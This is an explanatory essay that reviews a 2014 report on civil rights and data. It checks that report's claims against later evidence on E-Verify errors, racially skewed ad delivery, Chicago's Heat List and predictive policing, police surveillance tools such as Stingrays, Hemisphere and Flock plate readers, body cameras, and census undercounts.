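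The White House added that errors had fallen since. By Westat's figures, the error rate for citizens fell from 0.6 per cent in spring 2005 to 0.2 per cent in spring 2010, but the rate for noncitizens rose from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent. The system as a whole became more accurate, while the noncitizens' error rate went from two and a half times the citizens' rate to ten times. Westat attributes much of this to two changes. From October 2005 E-Verify checked every noncitizen against Homeland Security's records, which produced more wrong notices but caught more unauthorised workers, an estimated 18,000 in fiscal 2009. From 2008 it also consulted naturalisation records before rejecting someone who claimed to be a citizen, which helped naturalised workers.

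Westat concluded that equal error rates were not a practical goal because a noncitizen's right to work, unlike a citizen's, can change several times. This explains part of the gap in error rates, but it doesn't justify a $450 fee to correct a name or weeks-long delays in recording new arrivals.

All these rates count only people whom the system eventually cleared, so they leave out the workers who were hurt most. Westat estimated that about 12,000 more authorised workers received final notices in fiscal 2009, about 6 per cent of all final notices. Westat thought the share would have been about 1 per cent if every employer had told workers about the problem and how to contest it, which suggests that most of these bad records threatened someone's job because an employer did not pass on a letter.

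The latest figures come from Jenks (2025), who advocates making the system compulsory. *E-Verify*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, quotes government data for 43.5 million checks in fiscal 2024. The system cleared 72,121 people, or 0.17 per cent, after an initial mismatch. The rate was 0.19 per cent in the first half of fiscal 2025, and the National Immigration Forum gives 0.15 per cent for 2017. These rates are lower than the 0.3 per cent that Westat found overall, but they have not been falling lately. They are also not broken down by citizenship, so nobody can tell from them whether the gap that concerned Robinson + Yu has closed. Another 234,660 people did not contest their notices in 2024. Jenks takes this to mean that they were generally unauthorised. That is probably true of most of them, but Westat found that some employers did not tell workers about their notices, so it may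 not be true of all.

Contesting an E‑Verify mismatch notice doesn't always work. In spring 2025, a fault may have sent final notices to workers who had already gone to a Social Security office to fix the mismatch, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *E‑Verify Alert Regarding Mismatch Case Issue* (2025). Employers were advised not to dismiss anyone because of those notices.

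E‑Verify now reaches many more people than it did in 2014, when Robinson + Yu counted over 500,000 employers using it. By June 2025 nearly 1.4 million did, or 14 per cent of American employers, according to Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification*. The Independent, using a different count of employers, puts the share at about a fifth. Twenty-one states have laws that require or expand its use, but every federal bill to make it universal has failed. McConnell, Dellon and colleagues (2026), in *E‑Verify*, describe attempts this year to widen the state mandates, including a failed Florida bill.

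Federal pressure has also increased. In November 2026 the government flagged 1,579 contractors, with more than $53 billion in contracts, over possible gaps in their use of E-Verify (Betz and Mizell, 2026, *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown*). The same month it published guidance on finding current employees whose work permits it has invalidated, according to Littler's *E-Verify Update*. Employers once used the system mainly to check new hires. If they also use it to monitor existing staff, an out-of-date immigration record could threaten a job someone has held for years.

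### Arrest ads and what a system learns

Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, searched for her own name on Google and saw an ad falsely suggesting that she had an arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records about people. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether such ads appeared more often in searches for names common among black Americans.

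She searched for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's ads. The first names came from earlier research on names given mostly to black or mostly to white babies. For names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, the ads suggested an arrest in 81 to 86 per cent of searches on one site and 92 to 95 per cent on the other. For Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the ranges were 23 to 29 per cent and 0 to 60 per cent. These are striking examples, not averages. Overall, on the site with more of the ads, a black-identifying name was 25 per cent more likely to get an arrest ad, at roughly 60 per cent against 48. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that drew arrest ads at least 81 per cent of the time. The wording did not depend on whether the company had an arrest record for the name.

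Sweeney's study is good evidence of a racial pattern but can't establish its cause. An advertiser gave Google several versions of an ad and paid only when somebody clicked. Sweeney suggested that if Google's software learned which version drew more clicks, it would show them at random at first, then favour the arrest version for black-identifying names if people clicked on it more often with those names. Robinson + Yu quote this passage, including the "if", but state as fact that the pattern "happens because Google's software automatically learns" from clicks. Instant Checkmate said that it gave Google the same text for groups of surnames and did not sort by first name. If that was accurate, it fits Sweeney's explanation. Google and Instant Checkmate both denied racial profiling, and Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* notes that the cause is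 hard to pinpoint without more access to Google's system.

Later researchers got closer to the cause by buying the ads themselves. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran job and housing ads on Facebook with the same budgets and target audiences. Rieke, who co-wrote the 2014 report, was one of them. Facebook showed the ads to different groups of people, though the researchers had not asked it to. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female, and ads for taxi companies one that was about 75 per cent black.

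They also made some ad pictures almost fully transparent, so that people saw a blank space but a computer could read the image. Facebook still sent stereotypically male and female pictures to different audiences. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook must have been predicting their interest from the image. This makes Sweeney's general idea more plausible, but it concerns a different company several years later and doesn't show what Google's software did with the arrest ads.

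Competition among advertisers, as well as users' clicks, can skew who sees an ad. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, advertised science and technology careers in 191 countries and found that over 20 per cent more men than women saw the ad. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, but the ad reached fewer women because other advertisers were willing to pay more for their attention. Removing every biased click from the training data would not have fixed this.

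Some job ads may also reach different groups because the groups have different qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for this by pairing jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, such as delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more are women. Facebook's ad delivery still followed the existing split between men and women. LinkedIn's did not, so automated advertising does not inevitably produce this skew.

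Legal settlements addressed ad targeting before they addressed ad delivery. In March 2019 Facebook settled with civil rights groups and agreed to stop advertisers from choosing audiences by age, sex or postcode for housing, job and credit ads. The experiments by Ali and colleagues showed that this was not enough, because the skew appeared after advertisers had made their choices. In June 2022 Facebook, now called Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the Justice Department. It paid a penalty of $115,054, small for a company of its size, and agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing ad with everyone eligible to see it, and narrows the differences by sex and estimated race. The target was a gap of no more than 10 per cent in 91.7 per cent of the larger ad campaigns for sex, and in 81 per cent of them for race. Meta extended the system to job and credit ads.

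Court oversight of the settlement was due to end in June 2026, and federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact cases. The settlement did not cover education. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, DC, alleging that its system steered for-profit college ads disproportionately to black users.

### Chicago's Heat List

Police in Chicago used a computer-generated ranking, officially the Strategic Subject List but better known as the Heat List, to help choose people for home visits. The list included people rated likely to take part in a violent crime or become victims of one, whether or not they were under investigation. During the visits, officers offered social services and warned of the sentences that people with certain past convictions could face.

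The city never published a full description of the inputs. Robinson + Yu gathered press reports that mentioned arrests, warrants, parole status, weapons and drug charges, the records of acquaintances, and whether a person had been shot or knew somebody who had. The designer, Miles Wernick of the Illinois Institute of Technology, denied that the program used "any racial, neighborhood, or other such information". Even if that was true, arrests can act as a proxy for race and neighborhood. A later version of the data, which the city released in 2017, had scores for nearly 400,000 people. Kunichoff and Sier (2017) calculated in Chicago magazine that these people included 56 per cent of the city's black men in their twenties.

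Chicago Mayor Rahm Emanuel said that none of 60 people whom the police had visited had since been involved in a new felony arrest, but he offered no comparison with similar people who had not been visited. Without that comparison, we can't tell how meaningful the result is. If 2 per cent of such people would have been arrested for a felony over the same period anyway, the chance of no arrests among 60 would be about 30 per cent even if the visits did nothing. If the usual rate was 5 per cent, that chance falls to about 5 per cent and the result starts to look meaningful.

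### How records can feed on themselves

Robinson + Yu also warn of an "echo chamber" in the older kind of predictive policing, which maps where crime is likely. Police detect more of the crime in areas they patrol heavily, so these areas' share of crime looks larger in police records than it is. Police then use those records to decide where to patrol next.

In an invented example of the loop, two districts each have 100 crimes a year. Police send 60 per cent of patrols to the first district and detect 60 of its crimes, and send 40 per cent to the second and detect 40. Their records now contain 50 per cent more crime for the first district, although both had the same number of crimes. What happens next depends on how police use the records and on whether victims report crimes themselves.

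| Assumption | Recorded crimes, year 1 | Share of patrols, year 2 | Recorded crimes, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols match recorded crime | 60 and 40 | 60% and 40% | 60 and 40 |
| 70% of patrols go to the district with more recorded crime | 60 and 40 | 70% and 30% | 70 and 30 |
| Patrols match recorded crime, and victims report half of all crimes | 80 and 70 | 53% and 47% | 77 and 73 |

The error persists but does not grow under the first assumption, and it grows under the second. Under the third it shrinks, because victims' reports don't depend on where the police are. The loop is therefore a greater danger for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglary or car theft.

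In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a simulation that applied a published algorithm for predicting where crime will occur to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to neighbourhoods where they already made many drug arrests, and would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white ones, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a field trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when officers followed the software and days when they followed human analysts. The trial gave no sign that the software was more biased than the analysts, but both could have inherited the same bias from the records.

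### Did prediction reduce crime?

Robinson + Yu write that systems for mapping crime "have proven highly effective in reducing crime". They give no source for this, though the report has 127 endnotes, and the evidence was much weaker than they suggest. That summer, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had published an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistically significant fall in property crime where police used predictive maps.

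A trial published the following year was more favourable. Mohler and colleagues (2015) reported that software-guided patrols in Los Angeles reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while analyst-guided patrols had no significant effect. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, the company that sold the software. The evidence is stronger that extra patrols in high-crime places reduce crime somewhat, but police can find many of those places with an ordinary map. It would have been defensible to describe predictive policing as sometimes modestly effective.

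The evidence for the Heat List was worse. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version, which covered 426 people in 2013, by comparing them with similar people not on the list. Those on it were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers thought the more likely explanation was that police had used the list to look for suspects after shootings, since commanders had received little guidance on how to help anyone, though the list may instead have picked out dangerous people whom the comparison missed. The department objected that it had since replaced this version. The study also did not isolate the effect of the home visits. If the researchers' explanation is right, the list helped to produce arrests, which were among the inputs to later scores.

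Chicago's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the police had shut down the list and a related model in November 2019. The inspector general found that the scores were unreliable, officers were poorly trained to use them, and access controls were too weak. The models could also count an arrest against someone who had not been convicted. This supports Robinson + Yu's worry about guilt by association more directly than any evidence they could cite in 2014.

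Other American police forces have also pulled back from trying to predict who will offend. Los Angeles ended its programme for ranking individuals in 2019. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people whom the sheriff's office had listed as likely offenders, and the office admitted in a 2024 settlement that it had violated residents' constitutional rights. Courts and parole boards still widely use risk scores, but for people already in the justice system. In Britain, the campaign group Statewatch revealed in April 2025 that the Ministry of Justice was studying ways to predict who might commit murder. The ministry said the project was only research.

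The European Union has gone furthest. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that help a human assess someone based on objective facts directly linked to a crime. A police force with a list like Chicago's could argue that old arrests are such facts, but it would struggle to link them to a future crime.

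## Secret surveillance, and records that protect people

Chicago refused to release the names on its Heat List, and the government keeps E-Verify's matching rules secret, so outsiders can't fully check either system for unfairness. Robinson + Yu repeatedly criticize secrecy in the later chapters of the 2014 report. They object to secret databases of car journeys and phone calls, but they do not conclude that governments should simply know less about people, since they also want more police video and a more complete census.

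These positions are consistent because the same record can help or hurt the person it describes. Footage of an arrest will mostly serve as evidence against the person arrested if the officer decides when to film and the department decides who may watch. It may also serve as evidence against the officer if the camera has to run throughout and the person arrested can get a copy. Robinson + Yu's verdicts depend less on how much data an agency holds than on who controls it, who may see it and what rules govern its use, though the report never states this as a general test.

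### Tools that police kept from the courts

A licence-plate reader photographs every passing car and adds it to a database, which police can search later to see where the car has been. Robinson + Yu cite an ACLU report that New York police drove unmarked cars with these cameras around mosques to record who attended. Brookings' *Police surveillance and facial recognition* lists plate recording among the methods used to watch Muslim communities for more than six years after September 2001. Fewer than 1 per cent of scans raised an alarm, but police often kept the rest for years.

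Police use a Stingray to find a particular mobile phone. The device imitates a phone tower, so nearby phones connect to it, including those of bystanders. An agreement with the manufacturer, Harris Corporation, barred the Tucson police from discussing the technology with any government body and required them to tell Harris whenever someone requested public records about it. In Florida, police emails showed that officers had repeatedly hidden their use of such devices from state courts.

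Hemisphere was a service through which AT&T searched its call records for investigators. The records went back to 1987 and grew by 4 billion a day, according to a letter to the attorney general from Wyden (2023), a Democratic senator from Oregon. They included calls by other companies' customers, because AT&T carries traffic for its competitors. An analyst could identify a suspect's other phones and retrieve the call records of everyone the suspect had been in touch with. If the suspect had 50 contacts and each of them had 50 more, one request could reach up to 2,500 people beyond the first 50.

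Investigators then concealed where the lead had come from, a practice called parallel construction. The White House drug policy office had asked analysts never to mention Hemisphere in official documents. If Hemisphere turned up a drug dealer's new number, the detective would send an ordinary subpoena for that number and present the results in court. The judge would see a routine request and have no reason to ask how the detective knew which number to look up. Drug Enforcement Administration agents had similar instructions for tips from National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance. Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, called this "phonying up the course of the investigation".

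A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence from an illegal search only if they know about the search. Secrecy can also hide discrimination. If police scan the license plates of cars outside a mosque and arrest the few drivers with outstanding warrants, each file will describe a lawful arrest. Only records of where the police used their cameras would show that they had singled out Muslims.

Police reply that disclosure teaches criminals how to avoid capture and puts officers in danger. In 2014 an FBI agent, Bradley Morrison, told an Arizona court that even minor details about Stingrays could help people defeat them. That is a fair reason to keep technical specifications and the names of current targets from the public, but a much weaker reason to hide a search from a judge, who can read the details under seal, or to withhold the rules officers are supposed to follow.

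### What became of the remedies

Robinson + Yu want police to adopt written rules on where they use these tools and how long they keep the data, to log searches so that someone can check them, and to discard plate scans that trigger no alert. They also suggest requiring a judge's approval for some tools and want a public debate before police deploy new ones.

Warrant requirements have advanced most for Stingrays. In September 2015 the Justice Department told its agents to get a warrant before using one, with exceptions for emergencies and a few other circumstances, and the Department of Homeland Security soon adopted a similar policy. Several states, including California and Washington, passed their own laws. But Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not always followed the rules. A warrant may also be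 a poor fit for a tool that reaches everybody nearby. Techdirt describes an August 2026 ruling in Mississippi against warrants for "tower dumps", which collect the records of every phone that used a particular tower, because the warrants were not specific enough.

Public debate has spread more slowly. Since 2016 more than 20 cities and counties have passed laws, many based on an ACLU model, that require some public process before police acquire surveillance technology. Most American police forces still have no such requirement.

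License plate readers now form a national network. Flock Safety, the largest supplier, has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, which scan over 20 billion vehicles a month, according to Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*. A police force can let other forces search its data. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched data from 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, to find a woman it said had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death.

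New Hampshire's law comes closest to the report's proposal on discarding license plate scans. It gives police three minutes to delete a scan that produces no match. Flock recently cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and began requiring a case code for searches. The company supports state rules but opposes a warrant requirement, according to TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026).

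Judges disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. In October 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma became the first federal judge to find that a Flock search had violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). A deputy had looked up a car, apparently only because it had a California plate, and received a month of data with more than 50 sightings across several states. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning in November. Lewis held that the cameras provide only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road.

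Each judge's description is partly right. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day. That is far from continuous surveillance, but it may be enough to show where somebody worships or sees a doctor. At the same rate, a search limited to seven days would have returned about a dozen sightings. The storage period therefore affects how much a search reveals, whether or not police need a warrant.

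Cities have acted faster than the courts. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, counts more than 80 that have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers. Tempe, Arizona, turned its cameras off in August even though monthly audits had found no misuse. Nearby Cave Creek objected that it couldn't guarantee residents' privacy once outside agencies had their data. Flock says its cameras helped close roughly a million investigations in a year, but the company's count doesn't show how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. Some studies suggest that plate readers reduce car theft.

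The White House stopped paying for Hemisphere in 2013, the year the New York Times exposed it. Regional drug task forces kept buying the service under the name Data Analytical Services, and White House money returned in 2017. That money reached AT&T through a grant to a partnership of police agencies in Houston, so the programme avoided the privacy review it would have needed if a federal agency had paid directly. The drug policy office told Wyden that audits kept the service strictly to drug cases, but officials in Houston told his staff that searches did not have to concern drugs. Federal and most state agencies could get a search with a subpoena, which many of them can issue without asking a judge.

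Federal funding for Hemisphere ended in September 2024 and the programme shut down, but ICE now buys a similar service. *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document that describes access to AT&T's "raw data and experienced analysts". The agency paid over $2.1 million in 2025 and over $2.2 million in August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *ICE Pays AT&T for Raw Data and Analysts, 404 Media Reports* (2026). The largest annual White House grant for Hemisphere had been $1.45 million. AT&T says it responds only to valid legal orders, but these include subpoenas that agencies issue themselves. Senator Wyden's office (2023) backed a bill that would have required a court order for phone records. Wyden and three other senators introduced a new surveillance reform bill in March 2026, which went to committee.

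### Officers who look up people they know

Robinson + Yu also worry about employees who use government data for their own purposes. They cite accusations from five states, including Minnesota and New York, that police officers had used official databases to stalk women, and other cases of officers looking people up to impress women. The NSA had confirmed 12 cases in a decade of analysts misusing its surveillance systems, mostly to look up people they knew socially or romantically, and was investigating two more.

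A list like this proves that misuse happens and shows what form it takes, but not how common it is. Estimating that would require knowing how many people had access and what share of offenders were caught. The NSA argued that its violations were very few compared with its overall activity. Robinson + Yu reply that most of the 12 cases came to light because the analysts reported themselves, so there were probably others. This is a good point, because an agency that relies on self-reporting will miss offenders who don't come forward.

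The Washington Post has since produced much stronger evidence about plate readers. Its analysis of police and court records, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of unauthorised use. In 26 cases, the alleged targets were wives, girlfriends, former partners, their new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet. A Georgia police chief searched about 600 times for the cars of his former girlfriend and her daughter. A judge refused the former girlfriend a restraining order because she could not prove continuing abuse, and at the time she had no access to the logs of his searches.

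Flock's system featured in 46 of the cases, and the company has 140,000 active users, so about one user in 3,000 appears on the list. An investor in Flock called the number "infinitesimally small". If checks catch only one offender in ten, the real figure is about one in 300, and the checks are often poor. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that in Norfolk, Virginia, the three most common reasons officers entered for a search were "cj", "stolen" and "inv", and that one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

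The institute's list now has 279 incidents, including camera errors and breaches of storage rules as well as stalking. Seven involve employees of one sheriff's office, in Hall County, Georgia, who lost their jobs or resigned in August and September 2026. An internal audit uncovered at least one of those cases. A county with no known cases may have had no misuse or may not have checked for it.

Thirteen states now require police to audit officers' use of plate readers, and at least eight have made misuse a crime. Flock offers a tool that flags suspicious searches, but only about a quarter of agencies had turned it on by August. Robinson + Yu were right to ask for audit logs, but logs protect people only if someone reads them. Several recent cases began when reporters or residents obtained the logs, which is a good reason to let people outside the police see them.

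### Body cameras

The report is more hopeful about police body cameras. Robinson + Yu thought a camera might have recorded Michael Brown's shooting, or even prevented it. They expected black and Latino men to benefit most, since they bear more of the harm from police misconduct. *Body Cameras, Big Data, and Police Accountability* (2018) notes that even groups that usually oppose surveillance, including the ACLU and the NAACP, urged departments to adopt cameras.

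Robinson + Yu admit that nobody had done a large study of police body cameras and call the evidence anecdotal. Their most striking figure comes from a trial in Rialto, a small city in California, where complaints against the police fell by 88 per cent from the previous year. All the officers took part, and the researchers randomly assigned shifts rather than people (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2015). Robinson + Yu mistakenly write that the department gave cameras to half of its 54 officers. Over a year, officers wore cameras on 489 shifts and went without on 499. Farrar, one of the researchers, was also Rialto's police chief.

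The 88 per cent fall in complaints comes from comparing the whole trial year, including shifts without cameras, with the year before. Complaints fell from roughly two dozen to three, and anything else that changed in Rialto could have contributed. The randomised comparison between shifts with and without cameras concerned force, which officers used 8 times on camera shifts and 17 times on the others. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and wearing a camera on some shifts may have changed how officers behaved on the others.

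By 2015, 95 per cent of large American police departments used body cameras or had committed to them, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Big test of police body cams defies expectations*. Better evidence came later, from a large study in Washington, DC, where researchers randomly gave cameras to 1,189 officers and compared them with 1,035 who had none. The effects on use of force, complaints and court outcomes were "very small and statistically insignificant", according to *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019). Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, so the trial may have missed some of the effect. Its results still make anything like the Rialto figure very unlikely for a similar police department.

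Later reviews report results between those of the two trials. Lum and colleagues (2020) combined 30 studies and found no consistent effect on the use of force, though complaints tended to fall. Williams and colleagues (2021) estimated that cameras reduced complaints by about 17 per cent and force by nearly 10 per cent. Complaints might fall because policing improves, or because people drop weak complaints or are afraid to complain when there is film.

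The rules for using cameras may explain some of the variation. Ariel and colleagues (2016) reanalysed ten trials and found that force fell by 37 per cent where officers followed instructions to record every encounter from the start, but rose by 71 per cent where they chose when to record. The researchers sorted the trials into these groups afterwards, so the figures are only suggestive.

Average rates of force are also a poor measure of film's value in a single disputed killing. In October 2014, a month after the report came out, a Chicago officer shot and killed Laquan McDonald, a black 17-year-old. A police car's dashboard camera recorded it. The city, which controlled the video, kept it from the public for 13 months, until a judge ordered its release. Prosecutors charged the officer with murder on the day it came out.

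Robinson + Yu had warned that cameras would need careful policies. In November 2015 the firm, by then called Upturn, and the Leadership Conference published a scorecard of the camera policies of 25 large police departments, which eventually covered 75. The eight criteria included limits on officers' discretion over when to record, access to footage for people who file complaints, and limits on face recognition. None of the 50 departments in the 2016 edition met all eight. The two organisations also objected to letting officers watch the footage before writing their reports, because an officer can then adjust the story to fit it. This position was considerably more sceptical than that of the 2014 report.

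### The census

People also lose out when the government fails to count them. Census counts determine how many seats each state has in Congress, and officials use them to draw districts and distribute money for Medicaid, public housing and schools with many poor pupils. If a grant provides $100 per person and the census misses 5,000 people in a city, the city loses $500,000 a year, probably until the next count. Civil rights groups want a full count because the census has long missed black, Hispanic and Native American residents more often than white ones.

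They also have reason to care who can see their census answers. Brookings notes that after 1941 the government used census data to help locate Japanese Americans, 120,000 of whom it held in internment camps. Congress loosened the census's confidentiality rules during the war. Robinson + Yu don't mention this episode, though it is probably the clearest American example of a protective record being used against the people in it.

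The Census Bureau can find some of the people it misses by consulting administrative records, such as government tax and benefit files. In 1990 it used parole and probation records to add between 400,000 and 500,000 people, many of them young black men. The Bureau later estimated that about half of these additions were mistakes, meaning that the people should not have been counted at all or were counted at the wrong address. Mistaken additions can offset missed people in the national total but still leave individual neighbourhoods with the wrong numbers. Robinson + Yu accept the use of such records as a last resort, after a census taker has tried and failed to reach someone in person.

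Robinson + Yu warned that pressure to spend no more on the 2020 census than on the 2010 one could make the count less complete. The Census Bureau measures completeness by surveying a separate sample of households and checking whether the census counted the same people. In the table, which uses the Bureau's estimates, a minus sign means the census counted too few people.

| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
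| Native Americans on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% |
| White, not Hispanic | +0.83% | +1.64% |

The warning was right about the result, at least for Hispanic residents, whose undercount more than tripled. The increases for black residents and for Native Americans on reservations were too small for the survey to distinguish from chance, but both groups still had large undercounts, while the census overcounted white and Asian people.

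The report was only partly right about the cause. Tight budgets led the Census Bureau to cancel tests and to run its full 2018 rehearsal in one place instead of three. But the census cost about $14 billion, more than any before it. The pandemic disrupted the work, the Trump administration ended the count early, and its failed attempt to add a citizenship question may have frightened some immigrants out of responding. Robinson + Yu were more accurate about online forms, which they expected to save postage without persuading many more people to answer. About four-fifths of the households that responded on their own did so online, but the share of all households that responded on their own rose only from 66.5 to 67 per cent.

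The Census Bureau plans to rely more on administrative records for the 2030 census. In early 2026 it cut its main field test from six places to two, dropping tribal lands in Arizona, and chose a test form that asks about citizenship. President Trump had said in August 2025 that he wanted a new census that excluded immigrants without legal status.
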